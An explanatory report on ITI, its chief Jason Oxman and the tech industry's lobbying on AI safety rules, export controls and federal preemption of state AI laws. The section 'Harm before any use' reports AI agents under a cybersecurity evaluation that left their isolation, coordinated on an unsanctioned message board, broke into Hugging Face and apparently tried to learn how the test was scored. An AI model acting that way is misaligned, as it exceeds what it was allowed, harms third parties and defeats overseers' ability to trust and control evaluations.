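# Jason Oxman and the tech industry's lobbying position on AI regulation

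## Who is Jason Oxman, and whom does ITI speak for?

Jason Oxman is president and chief executive of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association for technology companies. Its roughly 80 members include chipmakers, cloud companies and several developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. ITI lobbies Congress, federal agencies and foreign governments on AI safety rules, state AI laws and chip exports, as well as older concerns such as tax and immigration. Oxman speaks for the companies that fund ITI, so his statements are better evidence of what they want than of his private views.

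### From payments to AI

Oxman has spent most of his career in trade associations. GW Law's *Jason Oxman*, a short university biography, lists two early posts, as vice-president of a Silicon Valley technology company and as general counsel of a technology trade association. He joined the Consumer Technology Association in 2006, according to ITIF's *Jason Oxman*, and was its senior vice-president for industry affairs. From 2012 he ran ETA, the payments industry's trade association, which had about 500 member companies.

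ITI's board elected Oxman in January 2019, and he started at the end of February. He replaced Dean Garfield, who had led ITI since 2009 and left for Netflix. CEO Update's *ITI chooses another tech association leader as CEO* reported that Brian Huseman, an Amazon vice-president, chaired the search committee. It also reported that ITI had about 70 member companies and revenue of $14 million in its latest tax filing at the time.

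Oxman also holds several outside posts, according to a 2025 speaker profile from Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association. He sits on the boards of the American Society of Association Executives (ASAE), the American National Standards Institute and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank. At ASAE he chairs the Association Coalition for AI, which promotes the responsible use of AI within associations. The coalition is a different kind of body from ITI, but it gives him a second platform on AI.

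The ITIF seat matters more for anyone weighing evidence on AI policy, because the think tank and the trade association draw support from many of the same companies. ITIF lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia among its donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. It also lists "ITIC", which is almost certainly ITI, whose web domain uses those initials. ITIF describes itself as independent and nonpartisan, but a legislator should not treat ITI and ITIF as unconnected sources when they agree on a policy.

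### What the members pay for

A trade association does political work that its members would otherwise do separately. Its staff submit written comments on agencies' draft rules, testify to legislators, write letters about pending bills and meet officials. Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) dates ITI to 1916, so the organisation was doing this work long before AI policy became an issue.

Comments on drafts are the least visible part of ITI's work and often the most detailed. In April 2022 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was drafting its AI Risk Management Framework (NIST AI RMF), a voluntary guide to identifying and handling the risks of AI systems. ITI (2022) asked NIST to separate systems that deal with people, such as hiring tools, from systems that do not, such as software that finds defects on a factory floor. ITI also asked for a "Respond" function for dealing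 with incidents after they happen, and a statement that a risk is not necessarily high just because nobody can measure it yet. The first and last requests would reduce the work for companies, while the "Respond" function would add to it.

Testimony is more public. Oxman gave the Senate a statement on AI in 2023. In June 2026 Mike Flynn, an ITI senior vice-president, asked the Senate Banking Committee to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in law and increase its funding (Flynn, 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). CAISI is the Commerce Department office that assesses frontier models, and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Letters tend to be narrower and to be sent while a text can still change. In September 2025 ITI wrote to oppose the GAIN AI Act, an amendment to the annual defence bill, arguing among other things that it would overstretch the Bureau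 of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls (ITI, 2025).

US law requires lobbyists to disclose the subjects they lobby on, and ITI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which its counsel signed in July, gives a fair picture of its priorities. ITI listed nine lobbyists, not including Oxman, and fourteen issue areas, from spectrum to space. Under trade it listed fifteen bills, most of them on export controls, and "AI Diffusion", a reference to the January 2025 BIS rule that would have required licences for advanced AI chip exports worldwide, with limits by country. On AI more generally, ITI entered only the phrase "issues related to artificial intelligence". None of the bills in the report has a title about the safety of AI models. Titles are a crude guide to what bills contain, but the AI legislation ITI named for that period was mostly about who may buy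 American chips.

Members pay for this through dues. Accenture's *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships* shows a payment of $250,000 to ITI, of which the consulting firm counted 18 per cent, or $43,750, as lobbying. Other members may pay different amounts.

The large members also lobby for themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that in the first quarter of 2026 Alphabet spent $4.13 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $1.56 million and OpenAI $1.02 million. At that rate, Alphabet would spend more in a year than ITI's entire annual revenue when Oxman took over. Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns on money in politics, counted $41.8 million in lobbying spending by eleven large technology companies and their leading trade associations in the first half of the year, about 10 per cent more than a year earlier. A company of Alphabet's size hardly needs ITI's lobbyists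 to get a meeting, but membership gives it the standing to say that the industry agrees with it.

ITI spends less on lobbying in Brussels, where it opened an office in October 2017. LobbyFacts' *ITI*, drawing on the EU's transparency register, gives lobbying costs of €600,000 to €699,999 for the year to November 2023 and lists twelve declared lobbyists, equivalent to six full-time staff. It also lists 61 meetings with commissioners, their cabinets or directors-general since late 2014, though the true number is lower because some meetings appear two or three times. At least two, in November 2023 and January 2024, dealt with AI while the EU was completing its AI Act. Oxman himself held a European Parliament pass from March 2022 to October 2024.

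### Where the members agree and where they split

Press reports from 2026 name ITI's best-known members. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) listed Amazon and Apple in March, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) listed Google, OpenAI and Nvidia in September. AppleInsider also included Microsoft. These companies sell to, invest in and compete with one another, sometimes all at once.

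The case for treating them as one constituency rests on what ITI calls the AI stack, meaning the chips, data centres, data, models and applications that make up an AI product. Flynn told the senators that a rule about models changes how cloud companies share out computing power and plan new data centres, which in turn changes the market for chips. If he is right, chip companies have a reason to care about model regulation, and model developers about export licences. Companies that sell across the country also share an interest in preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which does not.

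The companies' interests differ on other questions, such as who should be legally responsible for harm. A developer builds a model, and a deployer decides what it is used for and puts it into service. Each has a reason to prefer that the legal duties fall on the other, and a cloud company may be both. Interests may also differ between closed-model labs, which keep the trained parameters (the "weights") private and sell access, and open-weight developers, which publish the weights for others to download and run. A rule that made developers responsible for every later use of their models would be much harder on open-weight developers, which cannot take back a model they have published. Axios reported that Anthropic, a closed-model lab, was the only major company that did not directly sign a letter supporting open-weight models.

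A chipmaker loses sales when the US government closes a foreign market to it, while an AI lab that buys chips may gain if its Chinese rivals cannot buy them. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap in AI. In early September 2026 ITI asked the House and Senate Armed Services Committees to remove three export-control bills from the defence bill. Anthropic supported all three and resigned from ITI over the disagreement.

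An ITI spokesperson, not Oxman, answered that the "broad consensus position" of the membership was against the bills. That phrase is one of the few public clues to how ITI decides its positions. Consensus evidently does not require unanimity, since a leading AI lab could object and be overruled. A company's line of business does not determine its view either. OpenAI, like Anthropic, trains frontier models and buys many chips, but it was still a member when Anthropic left.

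Six months earlier, ITI had more or less taken Anthropic's side. Anthropic had refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models, and the Pentagon moved to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that AppleInsider noted is usually for foreign entities. On 4 March 2026, ITI wrote to the Pentagon that it was "concerned" by reports of such a step "in response to a procurement dispute". The letter did not mention Anthropic by name. ITI later joined three other trade associations in an amicus brief (a submission from outside parties) in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. One of the three, TechNet, said the brief was about the harm to the industry and to established contracting procedures.

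Amazon and Nvidia are major backers of Anthropic, as Reuters pointed out, so some ITI members had money at stake. But any company that sells to the government could fear the same treatment in its next contract dispute, which probably explains how ITI could support Anthropic even though OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, is a member. ITI could defend Anthropic as a supplier but could not represent it on chips, where Anthropic wanted something most other members did not.

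### The principles of 2017 and 2021

ITI had a position on AI before Oxman joined. In October 2017, under Garfield, it published AI policy principles that its member companies had spent a year working out. According to Inside Privacy's summary, the industry accepted a responsibility to design safe systems, prevent misuse and reduce the bias that can come from data, and it favoured doing this through voluntary standards. ITI asked governments to fund long-term research and to fit any law to the particular application. It also proposed that companies, universities and governments work together to broaden access to AI and help workers whose jobs it changed.

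The companies' commitments in that bargain were voluntary, while their requests to governments concerned binding law. Associations Now's *Tech Lobby Group's AI Principles* quoted ITI urging officials to "use caution before adopting new laws, regulations, or taxes". Of these requests, the one to fit rules to applications has lasted longest. ITI now calls it a risk-based approach, meaning that governments should regulate particular high-risk uses of AI and leave the rest of the technology alone.

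ITI published its Global AI Policy Recommendations in 2021, two years into Oxman's tenure. It said they were meant to help governments create an environment that supports AI while recognising that its spread brings problems to address. ITI had already supported AI's growth in 2017, but it was now addressing governments around the world, several of which were considering their own AI rules. In comments to NIST a year later, ITI still wanted different uses of AI to be treated differently and still relied on voluntary standards, but it now strongly urged countries to keep their approaches consistent. It had also become more specific about safety practice, saying that developers should document a system's intended uses and limits and that organisations should consider how people might use it in unintended ways.

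### The objection to industry lobbying

Patrick Lin, who directed an ethics and technology group at California Polytechnic State University, objected to the 2017 principles as soon as they appeared. He told Gizmodo, as Associations Now reported, that relying on the industry to regulate itself was "letting the fox guard the henhouse". He argued that nobody can enforce self-regulation against a company that breaks ranks, and that the process may be even less visible to the public than government regulation. In remarks made when ITI released the principles, not in reply to Lin, Garfield said that they would evolve with the technology and that ITI looked forward to working with lawmakers, academics and the public, but neither remark addressed enforcement.

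More recent critics have looked at influence rather than self-regulation. "Big Tech's influence campaign has burrowed deep into Washington," said Alix Fraser of Issue One in July 2026. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the European Commission's Digital Omnibus with the lobbying papers of companies and their associations, and finds close matches. The Omnibus is a package that would loosen EU data-protection and AI law. DigitalEurope, another trade association, had asked that data stripped of names not count as personal when the recipient cannot reasonably re-identify anyone, and the Commission proposed much the same.

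A match of this kind shows that the Commission and the companies wanted the same thing, but not who persuaded whom. On automated decisions, the two groups themselves gave most of the credit to insurers. They also put the digital industry's yearly lobbying in the EU at €113 million in 2023, and ITI's declared budget would be well under one per cent of that. The Business and Human Rights Centre invited ITI to respond to the analysis, but ITI did not.

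Flynn made the industry's case in his testimony, arguing that the companies' interests and the country's largely coincide. He noted that about three-quarters of the American semiconductor industry's sales in 2023 were abroad, and that much of that revenue pays for research and factories at home. The figure is relevant whoever cites it, but it can't settle Anthropic's dispute with ITI, which was over how much some of those sales might harm security. Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since tighter controls would hold back its Chinese competitors.

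## Which AI safety rules does ITI accept, and which does it oppose?

ITI accepts binding rules for particular high-risk uses of AI where existing law leaves a gap. For frontier models, it has backed voluntary rather than legally required testing before release. It has questioned rules that apply to developers based on the computing power used to train their models, regardless of how the models are later used. Oxman explained the reasoning to the US Senate in November 2023. That reasoning works fairly well for a hospital or bank that buys an AI product, but much less well for an accident inside an AI lab.

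### Oxman's argument to the Senate

In the autumn of 2023, Senate leaders held a series of meetings on AI called Insight Forums. *Written Statement of Jason Oxman* (Oxman, 2023) addressed the 1 November forum on "high impact" AI. Oxman's first recommendation was to regulate uses of AI rather than "entire classes of AI technology systems or sectors of the economy". The same technology can do both harmless and dangerous jobs, and a rule for the whole class burdens both. He defined high-impact uses as those where an AI system's decision could cause harm, materially affect people's access to goods and services, or put their fundamental rights at significant risk.

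He drew the same line for critical infrastructure, arguing that Congress should cover AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating and electricity, but not everything a utility does with AI. For example, regulation would apply to software that keeps a gas network at a safe pressure but not to a chatbot that answers questions about gas bills.

Oxman then asked Congress to see first how companies were using the NIST AI RMF, then work out which risks existing law already covers, and legislate only for the gaps. He listed copyright law for disputes over training data and AI output, the Federal Trade Commission Act for deceptive practices, product liability for physical injury, civil rights law for discrimination, health privacy rules, and the law on online speech. Seven weeks earlier, Rob Strayer, ITI's head of policy, had given another Senate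 panel much the same list in *Written Testimony of Rob Strayer* (Strayer, 2023). Strayer acknowledged one clear gap, the lack of a federal privacy law, and wanted Congress to fill it.

A list of statutes that someone could sue under doesn't establish that they would win. On copyright, Oxman did not say whether a company infringes when it trains a model on protected work without permission. His approach would leave that question to the courts, at least until Congress found existing law inadequate.

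Last, he recommended dividing duties between developer and deployer. The developer should manage the risks of the model itself because it chooses the training data and the tests, while the deployer knows what the model is for and so should assess the risks of that use.

### A hospital and a general-purpose model

Oxman gave a hospital as an example of a deployer. If a hospital bought access to a general-purpose language model and used it to rank emergency patients by urgency, the developer would owe the hospital an honest account of what the model can and cannot do. In a letter to NIST, ITI (2024) listed what such an account might contain: the training data, the steps taken against bias, the intended uses, the known limits and how the developer measured performance.

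The hospital would have to do the rest: check the rankings against its own cases, decide when a doctor must review them, and tell patients about the system, since Strayer wanted deployers to handle disclosure. In a paper on transparency, ITI (2022) suggested that legislation could let people challenge AI decisions that may harm their fundamental rights, provided that source code stayed protected. If a company sold the ranking tool as a medical device, the Food and Drug Administration would also review its safety before release and require the manufacturer to track it afterwards. Oxman thought the agency was already regulating such devices effectively. His approach would add hardly any duties if the hospital used the same model to draft its staff newsletter.

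The division is sensible, but it depends on the developer passing on what it knows. Suppose the model underrates chest pain in women. If the developer found this and told the hospital, the hospital should have guarded against it. If the developer's tests missed it, the hospital could find it only through its own testing, probably after some patients had waited too long. Oxman asked developers to document a model's limits "to the best of their ability", but proposed no penalty for developers that test badly or withhold results. A large hospital group could write such a penalty into its contract, but a small hospital would probably have to accept the developer's terms and much of the risk.

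### Harm before any use

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No hospital, bank or other customer was involved in the attack. In August, the independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

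Oxman's division of duties between developers and deployers is easy to apply here. OpenAI both built the agents and put them to work, so it was responsible in either role. His reliance on existing law is harder to apply. He described product liability as covering physical injury, and none of the other laws he listed is an obvious fit. Other law may still apply, and a lawsuit may make the next developer more careful, though it can be brought only after the break-in. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

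The rule about uses is the hardest to defend. Congress could cover tests of hacking agents by treating an evaluation as a use and adding those tests to the high-impact list. But to decide which tests belong on the list, a regulator would have to consider how capable the agents are, and the result would be a rule for a class of technology, which Oxman advised against.

Admittedly, the forum was about high-impact uses, and the Senate held a separate one on catastrophic risk that December. But he concluded in general terms that the government's role should be "limited to addressing critical risks in specific use cases".

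Others have proposed rules that apply earlier. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that after the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a pending bill to cover model containment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), published before the incident, recommends that auditors examine a whole company, including its internal use of models, information security and safety decision-making. Neither proposal requires regulating minor uses of AI, such as a hospital's newsletter. Congress could keep Oxman's approach for most AI and add duties for the few companies that build frontier models.

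### ITI and the Biden administration

ITI has most favoured the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, which its members helped develop. Strayer told senators that ITI had encouraged the administration to explore including the framework in federal contracts. Including it in contracts would make the voluntary framework mandatory, but only for companies that choose to sell to the government.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed two days before Oxman's statement, went further. It used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make developers of the largest models report to the Commerce Department. Lang (2023), the vice-president in charge of ITI's AI policy, gave ITI's response to a House subcommittee two weeks later in *Written Testimony of Courtney Lang*. She welcomed much of the order, including its instruction that agencies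 examine AI within their own sectors, its pilot of a shared national resource for AI research, and a programme that uses AI to find flaws in government software.

Lang had two doubts, both about the part that applied to models rather than uses. One was about the reporting requirement, because she wanted to know who in the Commerce Department would collect the companies' information, for what purpose, and how the department would protect it. These were reasonable questions, and the government could have answered them without dropping the requirement.

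Lang also said it was not clear that more computing power necessarily meant more risk, and she asked the department to specify the risks it had in mind. The order's provisional threshold was 10^26 operations in training, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Her doubt was reasonable, since a small model built for a dangerous task may pose more risk than a large one built to write advertisements. But a regulator that wants to act early has few other measures. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training begins, while nobody can test what a model can do until it exists.

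The order also told NIST to work on red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. ITI supported red-teaming standards and asked NIST to distinguish tests of a model from tests of the whole product. But it warned that the reporting rule would make red-teaming "de facto mandatory" for some companies, and it wanted the amount of testing to depend on the risk. It argued that methods were changing too fast for NIST to settle on one set of practices. ITI also noted a shortage of experienced outside testers and suggested that companies use employees from outside the development team. These employees may well find faults that the developers missed, but they are less independent than outside testers because they work for the same company as the developers.

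In the letter, ITI asked for standards to help organisations judge how risky a particular system or use is, and gave a frontier model as its example of a system. So by early 2024 it accepted that a model could have its own level of risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that risk lies only in uses.

ITI favoured combining several methods of labelling AI-generated content, because none is reliable alone. These include watermarks, which embed a signal in the content, and provenance records, which show a file's origin and edit history. It suggested that NIST start with images that viewers might mistake for real photographs. It also supported telling users when AI-generated content might mislead them, a firmer commitment than it made on most subjects in the letter.

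### Audits and open weights

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, held two inquiries in this period. In the first, NTIA (2023) asked which policies could give outsiders reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, effective and safe. In its comments, ITI mainly argued that the depth of an audit should match the risk of the system, a point it repeated in a later letter to NIST. It wanted every organisation involved in supplying AI to adopt some accountability practices. It endorsed assessments, certifications and internal audits by name, but no other kind of audit. Both ITI and NTIA wanted companies to produce evidence, but NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* put more weight on independent evaluation.

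The second inquiry, which the executive order had called for, took place in 2024. NTIA asked about the risks and benefits of powerful open-weight models, whose weights are widely available, and what policy should follow. In 2023, as part of a case against heavy regulation, Strayer had argued that open models and cheaper computing would let developers move away from countries with stifling rules. The same facts can support more caution, since nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release. NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, so developers could keep publishing weights while the government watched for risks.

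### The 2024 framework and the voluntary reviews of 2026

ITI published its own answer on frontier models, the AI Accountability Framework, in July 2024. Burgan, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, listed its seven baseline practices. Companies should:

- assess risks and impacts early and throughout development
- test frontier models for vulnerabilities before release
- document their systems and share the information with others in the supply chain
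- tell users when they are dealing with AI, and roughly how it works
- use secure, accurate and relevant training data
- build security into the design
- appoint AI risk officers and train staff

The framework also introduced "auditability", meaning that a company keeps records of its risk assessments, though these records help an outside auditor only if the auditor has a right to see them.

According to Burgan, these were practices that companies should use "and are using, today". Members that already followed them therefore had little to change, although legislators could use the framework as a standard for the others. Lang called it a guide that policymakers could build on. ITI had been less keen when Congress tried to write something similar into law. Strayer told senators that a privacy bill had "prematurely" required companies to do impact assessments, and that its scope was far too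 wide. ITI's complaint about scope may have been fair, but less than a year later it recommended impact assessments as good practice.

Testing before release would not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. Secure design comes closest to preventing such a break-in, but much would depend on whether a company applied it to its own laboratory as well as its products.

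Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the change as a turn from governing AI's risks to winning a race, particularly against China. In June 2026, Trump signed an order that brought back part of the old policy in voluntary form. Developers can give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order calls for classified tests of models' hacking abilities and does not authorise compulsory licensing.

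ITI supported the order within days. In the testimony asking Congress to put CAISI into statute, Flynn called the order a "constructive, pro-innovation step" for Congress to build on. ITI had supported the office since before the Trump administration. In 2024 it called the work of the office's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, "imperative". That July, Oxman joined the institute's policy director at an online event on accountability, advertised in ANSI's *ITI and NIST Virtual Event* (2024).

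CAISI already has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A statute would make it harder for a later president to close CAISI. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reported that a House draft would give CAISI $100 million a year. In December, ITI (2026) proposed a federal framework for frontier models. Flynn did not ask Congress to let CAISI stop a release or compel a company to submit a model.

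Critics of the voluntary approach want those powers or similar ones. Senator Josh Hawley supported the June order but told Roll Call that he "would go farther" (*Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). His bill with Senator Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department carry out mandatory reviews. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter asking the Senate for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards set and enforced by the government (ARI, 2026). They cited that summer's incidents and argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

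ITI's best reply, which it gave to NIST, is that testing methods change quickly and a fixed legal requirement could soon be out of date. That is a good reason to let CAISI revise its tests often, but a weaker reason to make them voluntary, because the developer that would do worst on them has the most to gain by opting out.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, as the European Commission proposed it in April 2021, would have banned a few practices, imposed duties on a list of high-risk uses and left most other AI alone. That is close to what ITI means by a risk-based approach. Oxman took his definition of high-risk infrastructure almost word for word from the proposal. In a footnote, he advised Congress to legislate on "risk" rather than "impact" to match foreign legislation then nearing completion, almost certainly the AI Act.

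EU legislators later added duties for developers of general-purpose models, regardless of how the models are used. All such developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open models. If a model carries "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's main threshold, so Lang's doubt about computing power would apply at least as strongly here. ITI told NIST that it had "consistently contributed to the debate in the EU" on the Act. On the new duties, ITI asked in its letter only that American experts help align terms such as "systemic risk" across countries.

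In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with these duties. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all ITI members, signed it. Their signatures suggest that some of ITI's largest members can work with rules that apply to models, although they are not an ITI position.

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and the duties on general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The rules for high-risk uses were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It argued that the technical standards that companies need were not ready. ITI made a similar point in 2024, when it told NIST that formal checks of AI systems against set requirements would benefit from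 more internationally recognised standards.

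## Why does ITI want federal law to override state AI laws?

ITI wants one set of AI rules for the whole country because its members sell much the same products in every state and would rather comply once. On 10 December 2025, Oxman urged President Trump and Congress to establish a "clear, preemptive national framework" so that "businesses of every size" could build and deploy AI without "navigating fifty different regulatory regimes". MLex published his statement as *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'* (2025).

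Smith (2025) reported in *ITI Calls for Unified Federal Framework to Streamline AI Regulation* that ITI had already asked the White House science office that October for a risk-based federal standard that would displace state rules. ITI complained that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, causing "regulatory fragmentation" and raising compliance costs. Its list of obstacles also included conflicting federal rules and outdated privacy and copyright frameworks.

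### The argument for a single rulebook

With the unstated steps filled in, the argument has four premises:

1. AI products cross state lines.
2. Fifty sets of rules cost more to follow than one.
3. Small firms bear that cost worst.
4. The resulting delay helps China.

All four points have some merit, but they don't all apply to the same laws. The point about state lines applies best to laws on how companies develop models, while the point about small firms applies best to laws on how businesses use them.

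A developer trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so a California rule about testing before release affects what people in Texas can use. That is a good reason for Congress to set testing rules. But states have always regulated goods and services from elsewhere when the harm falls on their own residents. If a bank uses AI to turn down loan applicants in Ohio, the state has an obvious interest in how it does so, and the bank can change its procedure there without anyone training a new model.

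The governors' association took a similar position in November 2026. It wanted a federal framework for national risks and a continuing role for states in protecting consumers, workers and children, according to *'Humans must stay in control'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### How far do state laws conflict?

ITI's figure of more than 1,000 is the number of bills, most of which failed. A company may pay someone to track bills, but it has to comply only with those that become law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another trade association, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

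CCIA also estimates that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA's chief economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity, and it doesn't measure what companies spend to comply with different state laws.

Developers of frontier models have far fewer state laws to follow. California's legislature passed the first major bill to regulate them, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered the largest models whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. ITI makes much the same complaint about rules based on computing power.

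A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that relies mainly on disclosure. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks but gives them only 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

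These deadlines don't conflict, because a developer can meet both states' requirements by reporting imminent dangers within 24 hours and all other serious incidents within 72. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A company can pass an Illinois audit without breaking any rule in California or New York. The laws would conflict only if one state required something that another prohibited. Companies still have to deal with separate forms, definitions and regulators in each state, but a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue can afford that.

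*Congress needs an AI framework now*, an August 2026 op-ed in Fortune, went further and argued that the three states were more likely to create a "de-facto national standard" than a patchwork. Its author works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for state and federal safety laws. The prediction is plausible for frontier models, as long as legislators keep copying one another, but less convincing for AI law in general. Connecticut passed a broad AI law in 2026 even though CCIA had asked the governor to veto it, and other states may well write their own.

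### Small firms

Oxman's reference to "businesses of every size" doesn't fit the frontier laws well. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and California's requires developers above the same threshold to publish a framework. A start-up that builds an app on another company's model has no duties under either provision.

Small firms have a better complaint about laws on the use of AI. A ten-person company that sells hiring software in twenty states may need legal advice on each state's law, and it has fewer sales than a large competitor to spread the cost over. A January 2026 op-ed in Fortune, *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China*, called the burden on start-ups an "insurmountable barrier to entry". But states can exempt small firms or give them lighter duties without Congress overriding state law.

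Colorado is the best example for both sides. Its AI Act of 2024 put duties on developers and deployers of systems that make important decisions about people, such as in hiring and lending. Its form was close to the risk-based approach ITI recommends. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that the Justice Department later intervened in court against the act, and that the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. A court blocked enforcement three days later. By June 2026, Colorado's legislators had advanced a narrower replacement, which Jung expected the governor to sign. So a state can correct its own law, although Colorado did so under heavy federal pressure and two years after passing it.

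### China

Oxman asked that "U.S. leadership" be a priority. In June 2026, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that America should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China" through fifty state laws, FedScoop reported in *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The January op-ed in Fortune argued that Chinese companies benefit from a single national framework, though it conceded that Beijing's rules are not light.

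There is little sign that state AI laws have slowed the leading American labs. Flynn called the United States "the undisputed AI leader" in his June 2026 testimony, five months after SB 53 took effect. He warned instead about delays in adding electricity. He told senators that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, more than a third of the US grid's total capacity, while American projects can wait years for permits.

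Flynn's written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee did not ask for preemption, although ITI had praised a bill containing it only a week before. This was probably because the committee deals with export controls rather than state AI laws. But the testimony also covered critical minerals, liquid cooling and community colleges, so Flynn could have briefly mentioned state laws if ITI thought they were a leading threat to the American position.

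### From the moratorium to the White House framework

Supporters of preemption first tried to stop state regulation without putting much in its place. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig recounted in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). The vote was on 1 July, and later that month the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended keeping federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules.

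Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the day after Oxman's statement. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband fund. It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models and the Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy statement, according to the law firm Wiley's *White House Issues Executive Order to Promote National AI Policy Framework* (2025).

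Oxman needed Congress's help as well as Trump's to override state AI laws, because an executive order cannot repeal them. Congress can override state laws, and so can a federal agency using powers Congress has given it, but the president alone can only sue, withhold money and apply pressure.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page legislative framework. It called for broad preemption, no new regulator and no "open-ended liability" for AI companies, along with some protection for children and copyright holders, according to Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws* (2026). Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported that the administration wanted Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" but leave states some authority. The scope of preemption would depend largely on who decides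 which burdens are undue.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have taken on new federal duties.

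The draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) would have required each large developer to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", defined as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The framework had to explain how the company protects its model weights, responds to safety incidents and manages the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. This last duty would have applied before any customer used the model, unlike Oxman's approach of regulating uses. Independent auditors, licensed through CAISI, would have checked each company twice a year.

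The draft was stricter than the California and New York laws on audits and fines, but it allowed more time than New York for most incident reports:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if the danger is imminent | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risks |
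| Mandatory outside audits | No | No | Twice a year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million per day |

Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards. It also said the bill would preempt a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking. States could still have regulated the use of AI and applied their general laws to it.

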